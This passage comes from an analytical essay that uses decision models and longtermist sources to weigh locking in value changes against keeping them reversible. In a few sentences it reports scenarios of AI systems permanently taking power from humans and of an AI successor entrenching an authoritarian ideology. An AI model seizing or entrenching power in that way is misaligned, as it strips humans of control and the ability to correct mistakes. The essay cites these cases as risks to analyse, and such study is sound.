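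Reversibility also makes bold changes more attractive. Suppose a bolder change does 4 units of good a year if it is right and 8 units of harm if it is wrong. With p = 0.7, its expected value is 0.4 a year, the same as the original change's, so locking in either is worth 400. But with a review that is correct 80 percent of the time, the bolder change is worth 1,692, compared with 495 for the original. Listokin (2008) argues more generally in *Learning Through Policy Variation* that when policies are reversible, policymakers should prefer those with more uncertain results, other things being equal, because they can end the policies that fail and keep the ones that succeed. When they can't reverse a policy, on this argument, uncertainty is a disadvantage.

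Listokin also argues that a risky policy can be worth trying even if its average result is worse than that of a safe one. The ten-year trial of a reform that was probably wrong was one example, and such a trial can be justified even if the review is imperfect. If the original change has only a 30 percent chance of being right and the review is correct 80 percent of the time, provisional adoption loses 20 in the first 50 years and then gains 95, for a total of +75.

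If people could get an equally reliable review without adopting the change, they would do better to wait and avoid the loss of 20. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes a similar choice in health economics. A health service can approve a new treatment while researchers collect more data, or it can withhold a decision until they have the data. Withholding may be better if the treatment isn't expected to improve health on current evidence, or if approval would be costly to reverse.

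Losses from reversing a change can matter even when the change is probably right. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, provisional adoption beats waiting by 20 units, which is the expected good from the first 50 years. People have a 38 percent chance of repealing the change after the review, so waiting is better if the losses from repeal, including any lasting harm, would exceed about 53 units. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* makes the same point about treatments: when reversing an approval is costly, further information is worth less after approval than before it.

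American financial regulators have to defend the costs and benefits of major reforms in court. *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation* argues that sceptical judges have discouraged them from counting the information they would gain by adopting a rule provisionally, and it finds no principled reason to leave this benefit out. In the model, leaving it out would make provisional adoption look 95 units worse than it is.

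### The most that a review can be worth

No review can be worth more than a perfect one. Health economists use the same limit when they decide how much to spend on research. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes it as the expected cost of uncertainty, which combines the chance that today's decision is wrong with the consequences if it is. In the model, the most a review can be worth is the chance of a mistake, times the harm a mistake does each year, times the years left after the review. With p = 0.7 and equal stakes, that is 0.3 × 1 × 950 = 285 units.

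The discount has a ceiling too. After a perfect review, only right changes survive, so each later year is worth p. Locking in is worth p − h(1 − p) a year. As the duration grows, the discount therefore approaches

h(1 − p)/p

as long as locking in is better than doing nothing. With equal stakes, this is just the odds that the change is wrong. The ceiling is 82 percent for supporters who are 55 percent sure, 43 percent for those who are 70 percent sure, 11 percent for those who are 90 percent sure, and 1 percent for those who are 99 percent sure.

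The generation in the opening example was 80 percent sure of its reform. If a mistake would be as bad as a success would be good, it should never give up more than a quarter of the reform's value to keep it reversible, however long the reform would last and however wise later people would be. If a mistake would be twice as bad as a success would be good, the limit rises to half.

These limits assume that repeal returns society to a value of zero. They are higher if later people may also discover something better to adopt. If they could replace every wrong change with one that does 1 unit of good a year, a perfect review would make every later year worth 1, and the limit for the same generation would rise from 25 to 40 percent.

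### More than one review

The model allows only one review, but people can usually reconsider a value change many times. Suppose supporters who are 70 percent sure expect a second review in year 100 that is also correct 80 percent of the time and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. If people can repeal the change after one review and restore it after the next, provisional adoption is worth about 553 units instead of 495.

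If they can't restore the change after repealing it, repeal is irreversible, so they should wait for a second contrary verdict before repealing. This brings the value to about 548, even though they expect the change to do slight harm while they wait for the second review.

Reviews can be worth more together than separately. If supporters are 90 percent sure that a change is right, one such review is worthless, but two contrary verdicts would leave only a 36 percent chance that the change was right. People should then repeal it, and that possibility makes the two reviews together worth about 25 units.

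This depends on the second review being able to correct the first. Suppose the second review has some chance of repeating the first verdict and is otherwise independent. For the supporters who are 90 percent sure, the pair of reviews becomes worthless if that chance is more than about 22 percent, because two contrary verdicts are then too weak as evidence to justify repeal.

Research on juries gives reason to expect such correlated errors. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) implies that a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the correct verdict by majority vote if its members judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that independence usually fails because the jurors all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors won't help. Later generations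 also inherit much of their evidence about values from earlier ones, including the same books, traditions and omissions. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that independence and competence are in tension. Reviewers in year 100 who studied the year-50 review might well be more competent as a result, but they would also be more likely to repeat its mistakes.

Reviewers can also share the errors of the people who adopted the change. If 90 percent of a society's value changes are right and its reviewers approve all of them, the reviewers are right 90 percent of the time but never catch a mistake. Reviewers can therefore have high overall accuracy even when their reviews are useless.

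People who can keep learning also need to decide when to stop. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which a firm can adopt a new technology, reject it or pay for more information. The firm adopts the technology if the expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower one, and keeps learning in between. As uncertainty falls, the two thresholds move closer together. Reviews can similarly reduce uncertainty about a value change. Supporters who start out 70 percent sure should be 90 percent sure after a favourable review, which lowers the ceiling on the discount from 43 percent to 11 percent. A change that has passed several independent reviews may be a reasonable candidate for permanence even if it wasn't one at the start.

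Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2024), in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, model a buyer who learns continuously while choosing between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality. The buyer can pay to learn about the new product before buying it, learns more accurately by using it, and can exchange it for the familiar one for a fee. They find that being able to exchange the product leads the buyer to investigate less beforehand. A low fee also leads to an earlier choice, while a high one makes the buyer more likely to choose the familiar product. If value changes work the same way, making them easier to reverse will lead people to adopt new values sooner and on weaker evidence. That is sensible as long as they review those values later.

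### Discounting and doubts about the odds

The model gives a unit of good in year 900 the same weight as one today. If people discount later effects by 1 percent a year, the discount on permanence falls from 19 to about 13 percent for p = 0.7 and q = 0.8. At a rate of 3 percent a year, it falls to about 5 percent, because more than three-quarters of the present value comes before the review. Someone who rejects discounting on moral grounds may still need a similar adjustment. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that a war or a rival power will end the change whatever its merits, later years count for less in the same way.

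The model also treats p as known. Suppose the supporters think their chance of being right is either 0.5 or 0.9, depending on how good their moral reasoning is, and consider both equally likely. The average is 0.7, so locking in is still worth 400. Provisional adoption is also still worth 495 if they never find out which figure is correct. But if they find out before the review, they can follow its verdict when p is 0.5 and ignore it when p is 0.9, which raises the value of provisional adoption to 542.5. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) proves a similar result for firms deciding when to adopt AI. Spreading out the possible payoffs without changing their average does not change the value of committing at once, but it can raise the value of waiting or running a pilot.

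If the supporters can't give p any single value, even as an average, the case for the review is less secure. London and Mohseni point out that the guarantee that free information can't hurt may fail when probabilities are imprecise.

Overconfidence is probably a more common problem. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues argue that people are often too sure of their moral views, and that conformity, self-interest and attachment to the status quo make them too slow to change their minds. They suggest estimating the value of further moral inquiry from how often past inquiry has changed one's views, and by how much. Suppose supporters feel 90 percent sure, but people who feel that sure are right only 70 percent of the time. The supporters would value locking in at 800 units when it was worth 400. They would also see no point in a review that was correct 80 percent of the time, and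 would lose 95 units by ignoring it.

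## Whether later people would correct the mistake

Supporters of a value change can decide whether to allow a review, but they can't control who carries it out or how well. Some philosophers still think the present generation should leave its largest moral choices to later people, because they will probably know more. These philosophers have mostly argued this about the survival of humanity and the settlement of space, where a mistake could last for millions of years.

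### The argument for leaving the choice open

In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom (2013) imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it asks for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a future that seemed the best possible at the time but was in fact dismal. Bostrom thinks our present understanding of what is valuable may well be confused and that, if so, there is great value in preserving, and if possible improving, "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly".

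To become wiser, Bostrom argues, people would need far better knowledge and judgement, a greater ability to cooperate across the world, and more advanced technology, all without corrupting their values. He doesn't assume that this will happen just because time passes. Only a surviving humanity can meet these conditions, so Bostrom concludes that we must first avoid any existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic failure to achieve humanity's potential.

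MacAskill pointed out in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can still let itself die out later, or at least reduce its numbers, but extinction leaves no further choice (quoted in Rozendal 2019, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*). So even someone who suspects that the future will be bad has a reason to keep civilisation going until people know more.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that people today find many of their ancestors' moral views disgusting, and that those ancestors would find today's views just as repugnant. Moral views will probably keep changing, yet at each stage people tend to regard their own as obviously correct. A generation should therefore be less sure of its values than it feels.

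Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity act on this doubt through a "long reflection". Once people have made existential catastrophe very unlikely, they would spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a large scale, such as settling other star systems. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths for this period, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years.

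People can also pass on resources for later decisions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) suggest that a society unsure how to improve the far future could pay for research or invest its money until a good opportunity appears. They calculate that even a 90 percent chance of a later government misusing the fund within a century is only about 2 percent a year, while risky investments have historically returned about 7 percent a year after inflation. This makes waiting to spend money look attractive. Moral judgement has no similar rate of return, so the case for leaving moral choices to later people needs some other reason to expect their judgement to be better.

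The long reflection also has a practical difficulty, which Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson have raised. To make catastrophe very unlikely, humanity would probably have to make irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and human enhancement, which are among the decisions it was supposed to reflect on first.

### Why the worst futures may lack the option

An option is valuable only if someone can and will use it. Rozendal asks whether a future humanity could change course, and whether it would want to if its prospects looked bad. Survival has option value only if both answers are yes. But people wise and well coordinated enough to give up their own future for moral reasons would probably have made that future good already. Most of the bad futures people worry about involve great power without wisdom or coordination.

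Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same criticism of the idea that later people could decide against settling space. Those people would need good enough values and a good enough understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to resist strong economic pressure to expand and stop every group that wanted to go. Modest progress on each wouldn't help if it fell short of what restraint requires.

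Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers for the value of settling space. They assume a 50 percent chance that the correct moral view focuses on preventing harm, and a 50 percent chance that it is a balanced view that also values creating good. They also assume that the people in control are equally likely to be indifferent to what matters morally or to have the values we would reach through ideal reflection.

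| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-focused view correct, no option to refrain | −100 | −10 |
| Harm-focused view correct, option to refrain | −100 | 0 |
| Balanced view correct, with or without the option | −5 | 100 |

If the moral view and the kind of people are independent, settlement has an expected value of −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it, so the option is worth 2.5. If indifferent people would also refrain whenever settlement did harm, it would be worth 28.75. Good people's ability to refrain accounts for less than a tenth of that value because they would have done little harm anyway.

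Lukas Gloor reaches a similar conclusion in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018). He considers people who give most of their credence to views focused on preventing suffering and only 1 to 20 percent to views that value creating a very good future. Some of his colleagues had argued that even these people should make preventing extinction a top priority, because their descendants could always decide against expansion. Gloor replies that this plan makes people act on a concern for suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when thoughtful and unselfish people are in charge. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control.

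*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the same forum, asks why a world would be dystopian if its inhabitants were able and willing to reflect and coordinate. It quotes a guide by the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, who describes two ways people could lose the option. Settlers could spread so far through space that their civilisations could no longer coordinate, or AI systems could permanently take power from humans. The essay recommends spending some effort now on preventing the worst outcomes, since later people may be unable to. It doesn't recommend making extinction more likely.

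Gloor accepts that part of the option value argument survives. Even after a long reflection, some risk of harm would remain, and careful people could reduce it. Later people will also know more about the world, and what they learn could change which risks matter most. They might discover, for instance, that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe is a greater danger than causing it. And if many people come to value creating a very good future, they are more likely to create one, so the future would be better by their standards than it looks now. Gloor thinks these points make preventing extinction considerably, but not overwhelmingly, more important.

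How much option value remains depends on what people are unsure about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain that it is larger for someone who trusts later people but doesn't know which moral view is correct, since later people may find out. There is none for someone whose main worry is that later people won't care.

### From extinction to value changes

These criticisms concern extinction. A commenter on the forum essay objected that its title might lead readers to think that keeping options open never works. Repealing a law is much easier than deciding to end or confine a civilisation. American voters could repeal Prohibition after 13 years without exceptional wisdom or global coordination, because most of them only had to conclude that it had failed.

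The criticism assumes that the worse a mistake is, the less likely people are to correct it. This link is strong in the extinction debate, because the indifferent or malicious people who cause the harm are also the ones who would have to stop it. The link is weaker for most laws and norms. The United States, for example, adopted compulsory sterilisation and later turned against it, and it had elections, courts and newspapers throughout.

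Even a moderate link can matter a great deal, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten mistaken value changes each do 1 unit of harm a year and the tenth does 20. If later people repeal 90 percent of the mild mistakes but only 10 percent of the grave ones, they correct 82 percent of all mistakes but remove only about 35 percent of the harm, because the uncorrected grave mistakes account for most of it. A society that corrects most of its mistakes may therefore still be poorly protected against the grave ones.

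### Mistakes that protect themselves

Many later people will have learned the new values from parents and teachers and arranged their lives around them, so they won't judge the change from outside. This can strengthen support for a good change as easily as for a bad one. People today agree that slavery is wrong partly because abolition succeeded, and few of them worked it out for themselves.

A value change also affects who becomes influential. When a view becomes respectable, ambitious people have a reason to profess it, and institutions can promote those who do. In the early twentieth century, a young American economist who doubted eugenics would have had to contradict several presidents of the profession's main association. Greaves and MacAskill describe a much more extreme case, in which an authoritarian country develops superintelligent AI well before any other. Its leader could suppress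 every rival ideology and use AI police and soldiers to prevent rebellions and coups. If the leader eventually handed power to an AI successor with the same goals, everyone with the power to reject the leader's ideology would still be committed to it.

A change in values can even alter what people accept as evidence. Eugenicists classed the people they wanted to sterilise as mentally unfit, which gave others an excuse to ignore those people's objections. Yet the objections were some of the best evidence that the sterilisation laws were wrong. *The expected value of the long term future* makes the related point that "not everyone enjoys" option value, and that those who suffer are less likely to. If our descendants are selfish and benefit from the suffering of powerless beings, leaving the decision to our descendants does nothing for those beings.

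The damage this does to later correction depends on whether it affects good and bad changes equally. In this hypothetical table, supporters are 70 percent sure that a change is right, again with 1 unit a year at stake either way. In one row, the change does not influence later judgement, and people would repeal it 80 percent of the time if it was wrong and 20 percent if it was right. The other two rows show what happens if half of later societies approve the change out of habit, and what happens if supporters silence critics only when the change is wrong.

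| Influence on later judgement | Chance of repeal if wrong | Chance of repeal if right | Yearly gain from allowing repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Habit protects right and wrong changes equally | 40% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Supporters of a wrong change silence critics | 8% | 20% | −0.12 |

Habit halves the gain, but people who overcome it are still four times as likely to repeal a wrong change as a right one. Silencing critics turns the gain into a loss, because people become more likely to repeal a right change than a wrong one. A historian who knew only that people had repealed the change should then raise the probability that it was right from 70 to 85 percent.

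Before relying on later correction, a generation should ask how its change would affect potential critics if the change turned out to be a mistake. Under Prohibition, people who wanted to drink could still vote, organise and complain. A law that takes the vote from those it harms, or makes it a crime to criticise the law, also removes from politics the people most likely to get it repealed. The criticism of the option value argument applies to that kind of law almost as strongly as to extinction.

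### When later people undo a good change

If later people are free to correct mistakes, they can also make new ones. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and didn't abolish it again until 1848, so the mistaken repeal lasted nearly six times as long as the reform. Rozendal notes the same danger for humanity's survival, since a small group able to end a terrible future could also end a wonderful one.

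Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that option value in general can be negative if later people have worse values or reason worse. But they think the option not to settle space is very unlikely to do harm, because people who refrained for altruistic reasons would be unlikely to refrain only when settlement would be good. People have many worse motives, however, for repealing a reform. French planters, for example, stood to profit from the return of slavery.

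A simple model shows how correction and mistaken repeal combine over a long time. The model is hypothetical and doesn't come from any of the works named here. Call a society's state right if it has a good change in force or is without a bad one, and wrong otherwise. In each year, a society in the wrong state has a chance c of moving to the right one, and a society in the right state has a chance d of moving to the wrong one. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance, and the society is in the right state for this share of the time:

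a = c / (c + d)

If c is 4 percent and d is 1 percent, a wrong state lasts 25 years on average and a right one 100 years, so the society is right 80 percent of the time.

In the long run, a serves as the chance that later people judge a change correctly. If the stakes are equal, a change that is right with probability p is worth p + a − 1 a year if it stays open to later opinion and 2p − 1 if it is permanent. Staying open is better only if a is greater than p. The table compares the two policies when a is 80 percent, and adds an ideal reviewer who is correct 80 percent of the time and weighs each verdict against what people already knew.

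| Supporters' confidence | Permanent | Open to later opinion | Ideal reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

An ideal reviewer never makes things worse than having no review, but the society in the model can, because it acts on the prevailing opinion. After enough time, its chance of being right no longer depends on how good the original reasons were. Supporters who are 90 percent sure would lose 0.10 a year by leaving the change open to review by such a society. Real societies probably fall between this one and the ideal reviewer, since people keep records of old arguments but don't always read them.

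If we are 90 percent confident that a change is right, and later society judges correctly 80 percent of the time, leaving the change open to reversal is the better policy when a wrong change does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a right one does good.

How quickly opinion moves doesn't affect which policy is better, but it does affect how much is at stake. After t years, the yearly gain from openness has reached approximately

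(a − p)(1 − e^(−(c + d)t))

For supporters who are 70 percent sure, this adds up to about 98 units over 1,000 years at the rates above, and about 80 if both rates are a tenth as high.

The same formula shows why openness limits a generation's influence. With c at 4 percent and d at 1 percent, less than 1 percent of the effect of adopting the change remains after a century, because by then society would be about as likely to have the change in force whether or not that generation had adopted it. Greaves and MacAskill call this fading of an action's expected effects "washing out". They accept that it applies to some decisions, but not to those that could move the world into one long-lasting state rather than another. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, similarly argues that values and institutions might be locked in this century and shape civilisation indefinitely.

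The simple model overstates the benefit of leaving things open because it leaves out the possibility of lock-in. Suppose right states always stay open to change, but in each year that society is in the wrong state, there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone makes it permanent. Society will still be right about 80 percent of the time at first. But it has nearly a one in five chance of locking in the wrong state within 1,000 years, and it will eventually do so with certainty, after an average of about 5,000 years. If only people with the wrong values are willing to entrench them, a permanent mistake can happen even if everyone else is patient.

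A bad change can also delay its repeal without preventing it. Suppose people take an average of 25 years to reverse the wrongful repeal of a good change, as before, but 400 years to repeal a bad one because its supporters control what children learn. A society that adopts a bad change then spends only 20 percent of the time without it. For supporters who are 70 percent sure, openness is worth 0.32 a year, less than the 0.40 from permanence. The two policies are worth the same if a bad change lasts about 114 years on average before repeal.

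### Estimating how reliable later people are

The share a is hard to estimate from history. The abolition of slavery, the extension of the vote and greater tolerance of other religions look like corrections, but people today judge these changes by values that the changes helped to produce. Even if moral opinion drifted at random, each generation would look back and see a long movement towards its own views. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that our ancestors would find our values repugnant, but this fits random drift as well as it fits progress.

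A better way to judge whether a change of opinion was a correction is to look at why it happened. If people changed their minds after hearing from those a practice had harmed, or because its supporters' factual claims turned out to be false, the change is more likely to be a correction. A change is weaker evidence of an earlier mistake if it happened because the other side had been imprisoned or the practice had stopped being profitable. This test still relies on judgements about what counts as good evidence, but people who disagree about a reform can often agree on those judgements.

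Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect later people's values to be either partly similar to the ones we would hold after reflection or mostly unrelated to them. They think exactly opposite values are unlikely because people could want so many other things. Unrelated values can still do great harm as a side effect. Their example is factory farming, which exists because people want meat, not because they want animals to suffer. If later people cared about something unrelated to whether a change was good, they would judge the change correctly only half the time. That is too seldom to justify openness if the stakes are equal and supporters think the change is probably right.

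More time to think may not help people who start with the wrong values. A commenter on the forum essay imagines machines whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, but which first hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. The commenter trusts option value most when the same person will choose now and later, and much less when humanity as a whole will make the later choice. An individual can still become selfish or lose their ideals, but they at least begin with the values they want to preserve.

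### Considerations nobody has thought of

Both p and a are supposed to measure the chance of being right, all things considered, but people may not have thought of the considerations that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. This person would probably not have considered the benefits of science, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. People today could be in a similar position.

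*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates an argument that such unawareness undermines attempts to do the most good impartially. Applied to keeping options open, the argument is that the policy's total effect depends on possibilities nobody has imagined, including what later people will do with their freedom. We can't assume these unknown effects cancel out, because there are reasons to expect them to be good and reasons to expect them to be bad, and no reason to think the two balance exactly. An honest estimate of the policy's value is therefore a wide range, from very bad to very good.

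A little favourable evidence doesn't settle whether a policy is good. If the estimate of its value runs from −100 to 120, adding 5 moves the range to between −95 and 125, which still includes both harm and benefit. Calling it cautious to keep options open doesn't settle the question either, because later people might use their options badly, and a measure meant to preserve options might close them.

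Greaves and MacAskill think people can handle unawareness within ordinary expected value reasoning. They regard the detail that every model leaves out as similar to any other missing information. In their view, people can include a category for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and make a reasonable estimate of its value. They add that people can still compare the options they know about, even though better ones may exist that no one has considered. DiGiovanni's side replies that nobody has explained how to value the unknown category without picking a number arbitrarily. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the quantitative estimates are contentious, but they think no reasonable range of estimates would overturn their conclusions.

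*A case for ignoring unawareness* defends a more practical response, arguing that people sometimes have good reason to prefer an action even when their probabilities are imprecise and its expected value isn't clearly higher. They can also give more weight to simple and robust arguments, which lets them set unawareness aside when they decide. But a simple argument can leave out the consideration that matters most, as the medieval case shows.

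Even if the argument from unawareness weakens the case for keeping options open, it does not support permanence. The effects of entrenching a value for 1,000 years depend on unknown considerations at least as much as the effects of leaving it open to repeal. If both estimates are too vague to compare, people have to decide on other grounds, such as the effects they can foresee or what they owe to those a law would bind.

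Unawareness can even strengthen the case for openness if later people are likely to discover what the present generation has missed. Suppose supporters are 90 percent sure of a change based on the considerations they know, but there is a 20 percent chance that an unknown consideration would reverse their conclusion. Their chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent, which reduces the value of permanence from 0.80 to 0.48 a year. If later people take the unknown consideration into account and are still right 80 percent of the time, openness is worth 0.54. If they never discover it, they are right only 68 percent of the time, and openness is worth only 0.42.

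## What it costs to keep a value change reversible

In one sense every decision is irreversible, because nobody can get the time back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that if Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone for good. Likewise, a legislature that spends ten years deciding whether to end an unjust practice can still end it, but the practice will have gone on for those ten years.

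If every loss is irreversible, calling a loss irreversible doesn't help anyone decide when to be careful, so Sunstein looks for a narrower meaning and finds two. The first, from economics, is the loss of an option that later knowledge might have made valuable. The second, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something unique. An artificial watercourse can't replace a wild river if people valued the river for its origins and history. Nobody should therefore treat the river's loss as just another cost, but its value isn't infinite, since people make trade-offs even about their friends and children. Sunstein concedes that the idea of uniqueness gives little guidance on how much to pay to prevent such a loss.

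Suppose a value change destroys a moral tradition, such as the ethics of a small religious community whose children the state sends to its own schools. Later people lose a source of arguments that might have shown them a mistake, so they have less flexibility. The community also loses its way of life. Even if scholars could reconstruct the teachings from books, a revival would be a bit like the artificial river.

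The harm people suffer while others delay a reform fits only the second idea. When someone dies enslaved while a legislature gathers evidence, the legislature loses no options, because it can still abolish slavery the next year. An analyst who looked only for lost flexibility would find nothing irreversible in the delay. Option models include the harm as an ongoing loss from waiting, to be weighed against better decisions later, but those decisions benefit other people.

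### Degrees of reversibility

Reversibility is a matter of degree, and MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that an effect can fade without anyone undoing it. Suppose campaigners get politicians to care about an issue and later decide that this was a mistake. If they stop campaigning, other priorities may push the issue off the agenda. Or the politicians might have taken it up eventually anyway, in which case the campaigners' influence shrinks even though the issue stays prominent. The campaigners could also try to talk the politicians out of it, but MichaelA expects this to achieve less than letting the effect fade. Laws are different, since a statute usually stays in force until somebody repeals it.

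Partial reversibility is worth less than full reversibility. In the base example, with 70 percent confidence and a year-50 review that is correct 80 percent of the time, keeping the change open to repeal is worth 95 units more than locking it in. If repeal would remove only half of the change's effects, good or bad, the advantage falls to 47.5 units. A one-in-five chance that repeal will have become politically impossible by year 50 lowers it further, to 38. Supporters who assume the change is fully reversible might therefore give up two and a half times as much to keep it open as doing so is worth.

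MichaelA adds that postponing a step only partly preserves the option to take it, since the benefits start later and the opportunity may disappear. But delay can be worthwhile even if it brings no new knowledge, because the step itself may become more valuable.

### When caution is irreversible too

In the wilderness models, the cautious choice was easy to undo, since a planner who left the land alone could always develop it later. In climate policy, both acting and waiting are hard to undo. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows how bad warming will be. But cutting emissions means paying for equipment that has little other use. Economists call this a sunk cost because the money can't be recovered, even if warming turns out to be mild and the equipment proves unnecessary.

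Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the conflict between these two reasons for caution. People who expect to learn may want to emit less now, but they may also want to invest less in pollution control. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which the pollution is permanent. In that model, faster learning is a reason to emit less at first if cutting emissions involves no sunk costs. If some of the costs are sunk, faster learning can be a reason to emit either less or more at first.

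Pindyck's model shows how large the effect of sunk costs can be. In one example, a government can pay $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year permanently. Each ton already in the environment does $20 of harm a year, an amount that drifts up or down unpredictably. The policy passes a standard cost-benefit test once the harm reaches $16, and at $20 its net present value is $0.5 billion. But the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait until the harm reaches $32, or about $60 if the harm is twice as volatile.

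The pollution in this example is nearly irreversible as well, since only 2 percent of it disappears each year. Waiting is still the better choice because adopting the policy commits the government to its whole cost, while delaying a year adds only that year's emissions. Pindyck admits that treating all of a policy's costs as sunk may be extreme.

Some other work reaches similar conclusions. Larry Epstein had proved that learning favours more caution under some conditions and less under others. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither set of conditions. They then adapted an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information is a reason to cut emissions less today. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, adds political inflexibility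 to the sunk costs and notes that their combined effect is often larger than that of irreversible damage. By contrast, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, argue that learning favours flexibility more widely than most economists recognise. Large cuts may still be justified even if learning is a reason to make them smaller than they would otherwise be. Sunstein thinks the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible costs of larger emission cuts.

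With value changes too, either choice can have irreversible effects. Adopting a change may close institutions or break up communities that repeal wouldn't restore, and rejecting it may leave people to suffer harm that nobody can repair. So we may not be able to decide by avoiding the irreversible option. Pindyck's reason for waiting applies only if another year of delay does no more damage than another year of harm.

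### What waiting can lose

A year's delay can set a change back by far more than a year if the chance to make it disappears. Congress sent the Thirteenth Amendment to the states in January 1865, while the seats of nearly all the seceded states were empty. If it had waited for a fuller debate, it might never have found the necessary two-thirds again. Reformers with a bad cause can also think time is against them, as the Anti-Saloon League did because it feared immigrant votes.

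In the base example, the supporters could wait and adopt the change only if it passes the review in year 50. If the review would be just as reliable without a trial, waiting is worth 475 units, compared with 400 for locking the change in at once. But if there is more than about a 16 percent chance that the opportunity will be gone by year 50, locking in is better. Provisional adoption is worth the most, at 495, because the supporters act while they still can and keep the review. It may not be available, though, since sometimes the only bargain on offer is a permanent one.

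Waiting does 20 units worse on average than provisional adoption, but the outcomes vary widely. If the change is right, the people it would have protected lose 50 units over 50 years of delay, while if it is wrong, the delay spares other people 50 units of harm. Sunstein warns that when a society gives something up to stay flexible, most of the burden may fall on the people least able to bear it. With moral reforms, those people often also have the least say in whether to wait.

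A delayed reform doesn't help people who die before it arrives. This limits the reply some economists give, that it makes sense to leave expensive problems to future generations because they will be richer and better informed. That may be a good argument about problems such as building sea walls.

### When people learn only by adopting

Waiting may not bring the information meant to justify it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers a planner who decides how widely a society should adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b, and partial adoption scales both down. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the fraction of full adoption that the planner allows. The planner is therefore certain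 to learn whether AI is harmful under full adoption, but learns nothing by waiting with no adoption at all.

If the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the discount factor. The last term is the benefit of carrying on in the second period if no harm has appeared. With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9 (invented numbers), this is positive as long as the chance of harm is below about 49 percent. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt only if the chance were below 33 percent. (The threshold in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where this expression requires a plus.)

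Gans compares this with a model by Acemoglu and Lensman, in which knowledge about harms arrives with time whether or not anyone adopts AI, which Gans calls "lab learning". The table shows how much AI the planner should adopt in the first period, assuming the same numbers and a lab that detects real harms 60 percent of the time.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by adopting, reversible | Learning by adopting, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
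|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 30 percent, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner slow down. At 35 percent, the same prospect makes a pessimistic planner who would otherwise adopt nothing go nearly halfway. Only lab learning supports the simple advice to wait and see. Reversibility makes the planner bolder, as Listokin argues it does for policymakers.

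Gans doubts that labs can capture how people change their behaviour once a technology is in general use, and the same doubt applies to predictions about life under a new norm.

However, the model makes trials look more useful than they are for moral questions. It assumes that if AI does damage on full adoption, the damage always shows, and that harmless AI never causes a false alarm. A moral mistake may produce no such signal, especially if the people it harms have no way to be heard. A larger trial would then do more harm without anyone learning more.

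Gans also worries that by the time people discover a harm, one approach to AI may have advanced so far that switching to another is difficult, and therefore suggests funding alternatives before anyone needs them. Keeping minority moral traditions alive could serve a similar purpose, though it would have some drawbacks.

### Rivals who might act first

So far nobody has tried to take the decision away from the people who are waiting. In the base example, let x be the chance that a rival permanently imposes the opposite values in year 50. Opposite values do harm where the original change would do good, and good where it would do harm. Each later year is then worth −0.4 instead of 0.5, a loss of 855 units over 950 years. Openness is worth

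495 − 855x

and it beats locking in, at 400, only if x is below about 11 percent. If the rival would merely abolish the change for good, the limit is 20 percent.

The next table gives the highest chance of a hostile takeover at which openness is still at least as good as locking in.

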